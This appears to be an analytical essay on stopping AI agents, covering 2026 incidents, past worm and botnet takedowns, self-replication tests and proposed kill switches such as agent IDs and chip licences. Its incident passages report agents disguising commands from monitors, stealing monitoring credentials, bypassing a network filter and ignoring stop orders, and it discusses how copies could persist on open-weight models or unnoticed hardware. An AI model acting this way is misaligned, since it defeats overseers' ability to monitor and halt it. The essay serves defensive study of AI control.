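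The records that monitors depend on may also be unreliable. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions but reports that none affected the logs its monitors use. But METR found at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it examined, in which an agent made one command appear to be running while it ran another. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. An agent that used the method more widely could make a monitor less reliable.

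### Other stops that came late or left effects behind

In June 2026, an agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, but the access came to light only in August. People can't use a kill switch until they know there is something to stop. Once they find out, they can still cancel the agent's access, but by then they mostly need to establish what it saw or changed.

Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 outside systems. Ending the test could not remove the package from those systems, so someone had to find and clean each one.

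In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This stopped much more than the faulty tests and gave the company time to look for similar mistakes elsewhere, but it did not help the organisations that the agents had already reached.

A much smaller case involved OpenClaw, a program that people use to run a personal agent on their own computers. One user's agent started deleting emails and kept going despite typed orders to stop, until the user ended its process. The user noticed the problem almost immediately and controlled the machine, but lost time trying to stop the agent by sending it messages.

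Munirathinam saw the same failure in his experiment, and the same remedy worked. The lesson for someone who runs an agent at home is to know how to end its process before giving it access to a mailbox, and to be able to do so when away from the computer. Ending the process does not restore deleted emails, so the user also needs a backup or an email service that keeps deleted messages for a while.

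### Stopping a model for everyone

Some of the year's stops affected a whole model. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days. Accounts differ on how much of the decision was Anthropic's and how much was the US Commerce Department's. Either way, only the companies that host the model could carry out the suspension, and they could do so because Fable 5 is not open-weight.

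The suspension shows that a provider can stop a major commercial model, but also that doing so can disrupt customers whose agents are working properly. If the company with the invoice agent had relied on Fable 5 and had no backup, its hourly agent would have missed 432 runs over the 18 days, and its accountants would have had to process the invoices themselves. With a backup model, the agent could have kept running during the suspension.

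According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

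The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead links the pause to incidents during the summer. Both explanations could be true, since a company that has just dealt with several incidents may react more strongly to the next one.

Pausing tool use is less drastic than withdrawing the model, because the model can still produce text. The pause also came much sooner after the triggering event than OpenAI's response in July, although the company had far more reason to be alert by then.

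### What is missing from the record

Most public information about these cases comes from the companies that had the incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the attack, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The evidence for how OpenAI shut down its agents between 19 and 29 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

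OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says any removal important to its conclusions is noted in the text. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

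The main findings about how the attack ended are still fairly secure because they come from more than one account. Hugging Face and METR agree that Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, and OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this. The cause of the mass halt on 12 July remains unknown. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine how such behaviour arises in training and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

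Successful stops are also largely missing from the public record. If an administrator stops a faulty agent in two minutes and no harm follows, the company has little reason to publish a report. For example, if the agents had stayed contained after OpenAI shut down its package server on 5 July, the public might never have learned of the shutdown. These cases therefore show some of the ways stops have failed, and how much can remain after one succeeds, but not how often kill switches fail.

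| Case | Who noticed, and how long it took | What stopped | Scope | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, 5 July | OpenAI, after the server failed; eight days after an earlier alert | The server and the agents' credentials | Application | Other routes to the internet and the model's learned habits |
| Mass halt during the attack, 12 July | Cause unknown; OpenAI did not yet know of the attack | A large share of the agents | Many sessions at once | Other agents, the message board and stolen credentials |
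| Hugging Face's response, 13 July | Hugging Face; about 46 hours from the first command to the last action | The agents' access to its systems | One company's services | Agents still running at OpenAI, and copied data |
| OpenAI's shutdown, 19–29 July | OpenAI; 5½ hours from alert to first stop, ten days to the last | The tests, then the experimental model family | Application, then model | Files and data on other companies' systems |
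| Medicare portal | Access in June came to light in August | No stop in time | None | Whatever the agent had seen or changed |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic disclosed them in late July; the tests dated back to April | External cyber tests and some training, for several weeks | Application | A malicious package that had run on 15 outside systems |
| OpenClaw mailbox | The user, while the agent was deleting emails | The agent's process, after typed orders failed | Agent | The deletions already made |
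| Claude Fable 5, June | Accounts differ on who decided | One model, for about 18 days | Model | Customers' agents, which could switch to another model |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI; announced within five days of the triggering event | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Model | Output that does not need tools, and other companies' models |

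## Stopping software that has spread: worms, botnets and self-copying agents

Nobody has shown that a network-wide stop works for AI agents, but defenders have often tried to stop older malicious software this way. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. A botnet is a group of infected computers controlled by whoever infected them. Defenders stopped one worm in an afternoon, but another was still on nearly a million machines six years after they cut it off from its author.

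### WannaCry and the unregistered domain

WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, locked the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. Its victims included hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. A security researcher who blogged as MalwareTech stopped it. According to an extract from his account in Pixel Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack*, he came home from lunch to find reports of infected health service systems across the country.

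He obtained a sample, saw that it tried to contact a web domain nobody owned, and registered the domain. Healthcare Innovation's *How One Cybersecurity Expert Worked Out a “Kill Switch”* reports that he did this routinely and had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. He pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that receives and records connections from infected machines.

MalwareTech didn't know at first that registering the domain would stop the WannaCry attack. His *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains that the program locked the computer if it failed to reach the domain and exited if it succeeded. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) gives two theories about why the check was there. The worm's creators may have wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand, or they may have been trying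 to avoid analysis. Some laboratory systems answer every web request, so a reply from an unregistered domain suggests that the program is running on one. MalwareTech came to favour the second theory, which would mean that registering the domain worked because it made every infected computer look like a laboratory system.

Stopping the worm this way needed almost no cooperation, because anyone could buy the domain. But it didn't unlock files that WannaCry had already locked, and it couldn't protect a computer whose network blocked the connection. The domain also had to stay online, because each copy of the worm made its own check. On 15 May, Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the company had registered a second domain, because a new version of the worm checked a different one. Registering a domain would not have stopped a version that contained no check.

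### Conficker and the 50,000 domains a day

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier. Every day, each infected computer generated the same list of 250 new domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250 because the worm's author could reach the machines by registering any one of them.

The defenders had just seen a fallback of this kind in another botnet, Srizbi. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* describes how internet providers shut down Srizbi's control servers that same November. This was not enough, because Srizbi had a built-in mechanism that could restart it.

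Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, ICANN (which coordinates the world's domain names) and the organisations that run internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group blocked the 250 names with only a few errors, but the worm's author still moved nearly a million computers to a new version. From 1 April 2009, that version generated 50,000 names a day. The working group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries.

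The group mostly succeeded, but the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, without a domain. On 9 April, machines running it received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it.

Members of the Conficker Working Group told the Rendon Group that their main success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet and their main failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Asghari and colleagues later used records from the working group's sinkholes to compare the cleanup in 62 countries, and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. Several countries had set up national centres to help people remove such infections, but these had no visible effect on Conficker. The infections disappeared more slowly than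 people replaced computers running Windows XP.

Conficker probably persisted partly because it switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs, so automatic repairs often couldn't reach it. Some internet providers may also have thought that a botnet without a controller wasn't worth calling customers about. But the infected machines were still vulnerable to other attackers, and Asghari and colleagues found that some also carried a second botnet's malware.

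### Emotet and the removal module

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and later became a delivery service for other criminals' malware. Its infected machines received commands from control servers, which gave police a clear target.

On 27 January 2021, investigators announced that they had taken over these servers. Europol and Eurojust coordinated the work of authorities from eight countries (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021), which had taken more than two years (Schneier, *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet*, 2021). ASIS's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reports that the FBI had identified about 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

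The police used Emotet's own update function. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own module, so that infected machines would download it and then contact only servers the police controlled. BornCity's *Emotet Malware has been automatically uninstalled on April 25, 2021* (2021) says the module also contained a removal routine, which deleted Emotet's services on 25 April. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of infected machines at roughly one million.

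The routine removed only Emotet. Other malware that Emotet had installed, such as the banking trojan QakBot, stayed on the computers. The police clean-up also didn't stop criminals from infecting new machines, and they rebuilt the network in November 2021.

### PlugX and the limits of a court order

PlugX is malware that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. One version, which the US government attributes to hackers paid by the Chinese state, also copies itself onto USB drives. Computers infected with this version kept contacting one internet address long after the operators had apparently abandoned it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7.

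In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) report that their team at Sekoia received calls from PlugX-infected computers at 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses a day, and at more than 2.5 million over six months. PlugX already had a command for deleting itself, and its operators had not used cryptography to verify who sent that command. Anyone who controlled the address the computers called could therefore clean an infected computer with a single reply.

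Getting permission took far longer than the technical work. Sending the command meant changing software on strangers' computers in many countries, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. French authorities began removals in July 2024, ten months after the company acquired the address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 showed interest in removal and ten carried it out.

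Those ten countries' operations sent removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Sekoia, quoted in The Hacker News (2024), explained that the participating countries were not the most heavily infected and that some chose to clean only particular networks. In the United States, the FBI tested the commands, then used nine successive warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. According to the Justice Department, the American operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

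Whatever the courts decided, the self-delete command could not reach every copy of PlugX. The malware can spread by USB drive to computers that have no internet connection and so never contact the address. The command also leaves the USB drives infected. Sekoia wrote a second program that could clean a drive, but it worked only if the drive was plugged in when the program ran, and it rearranged the owner's files. The campaign mostly used the simpler self-delete command.

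### What the successful stops had in common

| Case | Control point | Who had to cooperate | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | One unregistered domain | One researcher and a domain seller | An afternoon | Locked files, and new versions with other domains |
| Conficker | 250, then 50,000 domains a day | Microsoft, ICANN and domain registries in over 100 countries | Months to organise, then years of blocking | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
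| Emotet | Control servers | Police and courts in eight countries | Over two years to seize, three more months to remove | Other malware it had delivered, and people able to rebuild it |
| PlugX | One internet address | Sekoia, French authorities, the FBI and other governments | Ten months to the first removals, about 15 to the last US warrant | Offline machines, USB drives and most countries |

In each case, the infected machines regularly contacted a control point that the defenders could take over, so the defenders didn't have to find a million computers. They also had a legal right to the control point, which might come from buying a domain or from a court order. The machines were running simple programs, which then followed whatever instruction they received.

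Defenders often had authority over only some of the machines the software had spread to. In April 2026, US authorities repaired home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over, but the court order covered only routers in the United States. The Justice Department notes that owners could also undo the repair with a factory reset.

Botnets without a central server are harder to stop. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders and updates to one another. Mozi, which infected routers and video recorders, worked this way. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent it an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, although many people had described the takedown as complete. Another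 team had counted about 17,000 a day in 2022. Mozi keeps spreading with nobody in charge because each infected device carries a copy of the malware and serves it to others.

Peer-to-peer botnets can be disrupted. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026) describes an operation against Sality, a botnet that had been running since 2003. CrowdStrike diverted the traffic between the infected machines while authorities in four countries acted against the botnet's domains. That cut the machines off from their operator, but internet providers and emergency response teams still have to find the owners and help them remove the malware.

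A channel that reaches a million machines is also dangerous when defenders control it. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A mistaken stop command could do similar damage, which is a good reason to test commands before sending them, as the FBI did.

### How quickly copies can grow back

Suppose that one sweep stops a fraction *f* of all copies, and that the survivors then double every *d* days. The number of copies after *t* days is the original number times (1 − *f*) × 2^(*t*/*d*). It is back to where it started when 2^(*t*/*d*) equals 1/(1 − *f*), which gives:

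recovery time = *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

If a sweep stops 99% of copies and the rest double daily, the numbers recover in 6.6 days.

| Share of copies stopped | Recovery if copies double daily | Recovery if copies double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 7 days |
| 90% | 3.3 days | 23 days |
| 99% | 6.6 days | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 10 days | 70 days |
| 99.99% | 13.3 days | 93 days |

Leaving a tenth as many surviving copies delays their regrowth by only 3.3 doublings. Slowing the growth often helps more. If copies double daily, stopping 99.9% of them instead of 99% adds about three days, while stopping 99% and making the rest double every two days adds nearly seven. Repairing the flaw that lets copies spread slows their growth, and so does refusing them new servers.

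Repeated sweeps can eliminate a self-copying program if they are frequent enough. If a million copies double daily and a sweep every three days stops 99% of them, the first sweep leaves 10,000. Those grow to 80,000 before the second sweep cuts them to 800. The third leaves 64, the fourth about five, and after the fifth the expected number is below one. With a week between sweeps, each sweep would have to stop more than 99.2% of copies to keep the total from rising.

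This calculation assumes that every sweep has the same chance of catching every copy, which is often untrue. If the first sweep missed 10,000 copies because they were in a country that refused to cooperate, the second will miss them too. The usual clean-up methods didn't reach most of the machines that remained infected with Conficker. The calculation is too pessimistic about growth, because real growth slows as vulnerable machines run out.

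WannaCry's domain check avoided the problem. Each new copy ran the check when it started, so the worm could not grow back until someone changed the code.

### What an AI agent needs in order to keep running

A worm is a small program that runs on almost any computer it infects. An AI agent also needs inference, which takes much more computing power. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, calls this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

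The harness and the model can run on different machines. A thousand hijacked laptops could each run a harness and send requests to one hosted model. The provider could stop all of them by refusing their requests, even if nobody found the laptops. It would have to identify the accounts they were using, which might be stolen. If it couldn't tell their requests from those of ordinary customers, it could still withdraw the model for everyone.

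Attackers can avoid this control by using an open-weight model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that in several cases people who ran into Claude's safeguards had switched to open models.

Self-copying agents still need hardware, mainly memory. A model needs roughly its number of parameters times the size of each one, plus some room for the text it is working on. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the open-weight models in the stop-request experiments, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces accuracy somewhat but brings the total to about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2 from 2025, needs about 500 gigabytes when compressed the same way, which requires a server with something like eight 80-gigabyte data-centre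 chips.

In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that today's smartest models need "massive data centers just to run them" and that few places in the world could host them. This is a strong point about the best closed models but a weaker one about open models. A company needs a data centre to serve millions of customers, but it can run a single copy of a large open-weight model on one expensive server.

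The protection that the hardware requirement gives therefore depends partly on how good open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then, but if it is still a matter of months, providers can switch off a new ability only during those months. After that, others can run an open model with a similar ability without them.

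Renting a server at least leaves a customer account and a bill, and the company that owns the server can turn it off. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, told Ortutay that an agent might get around this by paying for its own computing or by running on hardware whose owners "just don't know that you're there". Those owners could still unplug the hardware, but they wouldn't know they had a reason to.

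This suggests that defenders should shut down the machines that run the model before those that run the harness. If a thousand harnesses depend on ten model servers, shutting down those servers leaves the harnesses unable to choose new actions. The harnesses could start again if they gained access to another model, so defenders would still need to remove their credentials and programs.

An agent might also have no command channel that defenders can seize. Conficker's machines had to fetch orders because they couldn't make decisions, but a copy of an AI agent could carry its goal with it and work out the next step alone. Several copies would need some way to communicate in order to cooperate, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, but cutting that off would isolate them without stopping them.

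### Tests of self-replication

To spread this way, agents would have to copy themselves to new machines and keep running there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on the separate skills this would take. In controlled settings, success rates on its tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

AISI cautions that these settings are simpler than real conditions, so the results don't show that a model could spread on the open internet. A real company may notice an intruder, and a cloud provider may check a customer's identity. The tests also measure skills separately, while an agent would have to combine them to copy itself. If copying took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, about 8% of attempts would complete all five.

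Even an 8% success rate might be enough for an agent to spread if it can keep trying. Each copy would need about 13 attempts on average to produce another, so whether the number of copies grew would depend on how many attempts a copy could make before someone stopped it. Defenders therefore have reason to respond quickly even to failed attempts.

Thickstun told Ortutay that fears of an AI takeover of the internet would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. AISI's figures are part of that evidence, but an agent that carried out the whole sequence against working defences would be much more convincing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed one of the relevant skills by taking over outside machines, but OpenAI could still halt them by ending the tests on its own systems.

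### The warning about swarms and the replies to it

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars (NDTV, *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*).

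His argument starts from the Hugging Face attack. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he accepts that the attack did little economic damage but thinks a more capable swarm with goals just as wrong could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't regard the attack as one company's failure.

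Many security specialists disagreed. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She would rather ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality.

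Others questioned the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test with their safety filters off. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the security of the test environment was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack negligence.

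These replies are convincing about the cause of the attack but less reassuring about future ones, because a company can be negligent again and agents can do harm while following their training. A swarm could also do serious damage without controlling the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage supports his claim, since one company's mistake caused global disruption without any attacker.

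Amodei's timetable is hard to assess because, as Sabin notes, he gave few details of how a takeover would happen. The sceptics have the better case against a takeover of the entire internet. But no existing kill switch could stop even a few hundred copies of an agent on unlisted servers, and spreading that far would be much easier than a takeover.

### Knowing whether every copy has stopped

Even after a successful sweep, defenders can't easily tell whether any copies are left. They can detect a copy only if it is active in a place that someone monitors. If they stop seeing activity, the copies may be gone, dormant, or active somewhere unmonitored.

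Counting copies is difficult even when they are active. The Conficker sinkholes recorded internet addresses, and one infected machine can appear as several because many providers change a computer's address from time to time. The sinkholes logged 223 million addresses in 2009, although the number of infected machines was in the millions. Machines behind a firewall that blocked connections to the sinkholes were not recorded.

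Mohammed and colleagues used several methods to look for Mozi, and each found different machines. One method used a set of monitored addresses that recorded attacks from infected devices. It missed 172,706 hosts that the researchers found by querying Mozi devices for lists of their neighbours. A larger set of monitored addresses had received traffic from all but 6,065 of those hosts, which showed that nearly all of them were active. The first method alone would therefore have badly undercounted how much of Mozi was left.

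Waiting longer helps investigators rule out active copies but not dormant ones. Suppose they believe there is a 50% chance that they stopped everything, a 25% chance that one active copy remains and a 25% chance that one dormant copy remains. Their sensors have a 10% chance of detecting an active copy on any given day. After 30 days without a signal, the chance that an active copy remains has fallen to about 1%. The chance that a dormant copy remains has risen to 33%, and more waiting will not lower it, because a dormant copy produces no signal to detect.

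An AI agent could be dormant without planning to hide. Its model and harness might be in a backup, a scheduled job might be set to start next month, or its rented server might be off because a payment failed. Such remnants can matter for a long time. Machines infected with PlugX were still contacting its old address when Sekoia bought it, and a criminal could have bought it instead for $7.

Verifying that every copy of a model has stopped is easiest when a provider hosts the only copy. Every call then passes through the provider's systems, so it can check its own records and count what is still running. Even then it has to know about every version, and OpenAI took ten days to find the last version related to its experimental model on its own machines. An open-weight model has no central records to check, so investigators can report only where and how they searched and when they last saw a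 copy.

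## Proposals for a stop that reaches beyond one application

To stop agents on machines that nobody has listed, defenders have to either recognise the agents wherever they run or take away something the agents need. Researchers have proposed ways of doing both, from ID numbers for agents to shutting down the internet. Most of these exist only in a paper or in one company's products.

### IDs that an agent carries between services

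A service that blocks a misbehaving agent usually cancels one key, which doesn't protect the next service the agent visits. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that recommends media and shopping to its user. The agent works across search engines, forums and other sites, then malfunctions and starts spamming the forums. Each forum can block it, but none can tell that the others are dealing with the same agent.

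Chan and colleagues propose giving every running instance of an AI system an ID, made up of a code for the system and a code for the instance. A stop would then work like this:

1. The agent presents its ID with each request.
2. A service that notices misbehaviour blocks the ID and notifies the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user.
3. The deployer receives reports about the same ID from several services, investigates and shuts the agent down if necessary.

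If the agent has launched other agents, their IDs can link back to its own, so the deployer can find them too.

Services also need to know that an ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections would prevent an attacker from altering an ID on its way to the service, that digital signatures would prevent an attacker from inventing one, and that a cryptographic link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs would prevent an attacker from attaching somebody else's real ID to a different agent.

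A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), adds certificates, which are signed claims about an agent that the issuer can revoke. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use or how closely a person supervises it. If services shared a list of revoked IDs and certificates, they could refuse an agent without waiting for its deployer to act. The delay would depend on how often they updated the list. Suppose copies of an agent are active at 50 services and make 20 calls a minute at each. After a revocation, the copies could make up to 10,000 more calls if the services update the list every ten minutes, or up to 1,000 if they update it every minute.

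These measures don't work on an agent that presents no ID unless services require one. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how fast they can work, and that any strict ID requirement apply only where agents can do serious harm, such as in large payments. Under that rule, a forum could slow down an anonymous copy of the invoice agent but would still have to admit it, while the bank could refuse it access.

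People who run their own agents would need an easy way to get IDs. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. But if IDs are that easy to get, an operator whose ID was revoked can get a new one in seconds. A revocation list therefore works much better if each ID can be traced to a real person or company, even if only a trusted intermediary can see the name. However, less anonymity could deter whistleblowers, and a government could force the intermediary to reveal names.

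A revocation list also lets whoever controls it shut a competitor's agent out of every participating service. Even if the controller is honest, an attacker could forge an ID to get an innocent user's agent revoked. Certificate issuers may also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

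An organisation can already build part of such a stop by giving each of its agents an identity within its cloud platform and revoking access there. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, recommended this approach in comments to IT Brew.

Identities that work between organisations are less advanced. Since 2025, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing a way for automated visitors to websites to sign their requests. In the US, the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. According to ITPro, Congressman Josh Gottheimer said of agents when he announced the bill that "nobody can see them or verify who built them".

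### Separate entrances for agents

Websites can also publish limits for agents to follow, like the requests Munirathinam tested. Any site can do this without asking anyone, but agents may ignore the limits.

A site can enforce limits on agents if it controls how they connect. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. A channel could be a software interface designed for agents or a reserved block of internet addresses. If malicious instructions started spreading from one agent to another, an email company could close its agent channel while people continued to use their mailboxes.

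The company could attract agents to the channel by making it faster and more reliable than the pages people use. An agent that imitates a person would still get in through the ordinary pages, and websites' tests for telling people from machines are unreliable. Chan and colleagues warned that services might have to introduce agent channels soon, before agents learned to use human interfaces well. Some of that time has passed, because the agents in KillBench already worked by reading ordinary web pages.

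Closing a channel also stops harmless agents, so the invoice agent might have to wait while the email company deals with another agent's malfunction. But the company can easily reopen the channel after a false alarm, and its human customers lose nothing in the meantime.

### Model providers and cloud companies acting together

An operator who loses an account with one model provider can open another elsewhere. To cut the operator off everywhere at once, companies would have to share information and act on it:

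1. Each company checks who its customers are, and gives the others an emergency contact who is always on duty.
2. A company that discovers a dangerous agent sends the others identifying details, such as its ID, internet addresses and payment accounts.
3. The others search their own records for matches.
4. They suspend the matching accounts and report what they found.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes strict customer checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms. The checks would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computers, hold money or hire people.

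The July attack shows how a shared alert could help. If Hugging Face had sent technical details to every large AI developer when it cut the agents off on 13 July, OpenAI might have found its own agents in time to prevent the theft of its stored secrets six days later. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to read the alert, search the right logs and stop the tests.

Companies can share alerts only about what they have noticed. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The company that raises the alarm must also know whose agent it has found. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. A key need was to identify who was behind the attack before shaping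 an international response.

Coordinated action can fail even when most companies respond. Suppose an operator has accounts at ten companies, and each has a 90% chance of finding and closing its account within an hour. All ten succeed only about 35% of the time, and on average one account stays open. Customer checks also miss stolen accounts, and these companies cannot shut down open-weight models running on private hardware.

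A mistaken cutoff could destroy a business. If a criminal stole the invoice company's API key and used it in an attack, the alert would contain the company's details, and the company could lose its main model provider, its backup provider and its email on the same afternoon. To avoid this, providers could respond to a first alert with a temporary limit and fully suspend an account only after a person has confirmed the match. They would also need a quick appeals process. Rivals that agree to refuse the same customer may have to justify the agreement to competition authorities.

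The closest commercial tools let a customer stop only its own agents. One is Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. According to Axios, it can halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

### Nvidia's hardware watchdog

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run large AI models, launched a system called Sentry on 28 September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as an isolated hardware layer that handles agents' requests for access, monitors what they do and contains threats "in milliseconds".

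Sentry works alongside OpenShell, free software that puts each agent in a sandbox. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* explains that a sandboxed agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program, which checks the agent's permissions. Sentry adds a second check on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. NVIDIA lists three tools in the underlying software, which *Vera BlueField-4 STX* describes in more detail. One inspects the server's memory, one can block network traffic, and one can block access to files.

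The separate processor is the most useful part of the design because it makes the switch harder to disable. The agents in the July incident stole credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, but an agent that took over the main processor of a server with Sentry would still have to break into the BlueField-4 to disable the monitor. However, Sentry covers only servers that have the hardware, and HotHardware reports that it is available only on Nvidia's own servers.

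Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* notes that Sentry enforces boundaries set in advance. An invoice agent that pays a fraudster through its normal bank connection may not cross any of them. According to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*, Sentry can inspect an agent's requests and responses, so it might detect something odd about the payment, but a human accountant noticed only after two payments.

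Nvidia says containment takes milliseconds, but HotHardware found few details of what the containment involves. At that speed, a badly written rule would also quarantine harmless agents before anyone could object. Nvidia has an obvious interest in safety features that run only on its hardware. More than 100 organisations have joined its safety platform, but AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI have not. HotHardware attributes their absence to competition in chips.

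### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, which it called an operating licence. Sentry leaves control with the server's owner, but an operating licence would give an outside authority a way to stop the chip. Such a licence could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a small security module into the chip. The module contains a secret key that identifies the chip, and a public key for checking the authority's signature.
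2. Before the current licence expires, the module sends the authority a signed request that includes a new random number.
3. The authority checks its records. It might refuse if someone has smuggled the chip, or if the chip is in a data centre that an emergency order covers. Otherwise it signs a new licence containing the same random number and an expiry time.
4. The module verifies the signature and the number, and the chip continues to run.
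5. If no valid licence arrives in time, the module slows the chip down or stops it.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The module also needs its own clock, so that an owner cannot keep a licence valid by setting the time back.

This is a dead man's switch like the one Nitzberg suggested, and the length of the licence determines how useful it is in an emergency:

| Licence length | Longest wait before a chip stops | Renewals a day for a million chips |
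|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | About 33,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 million |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 million |
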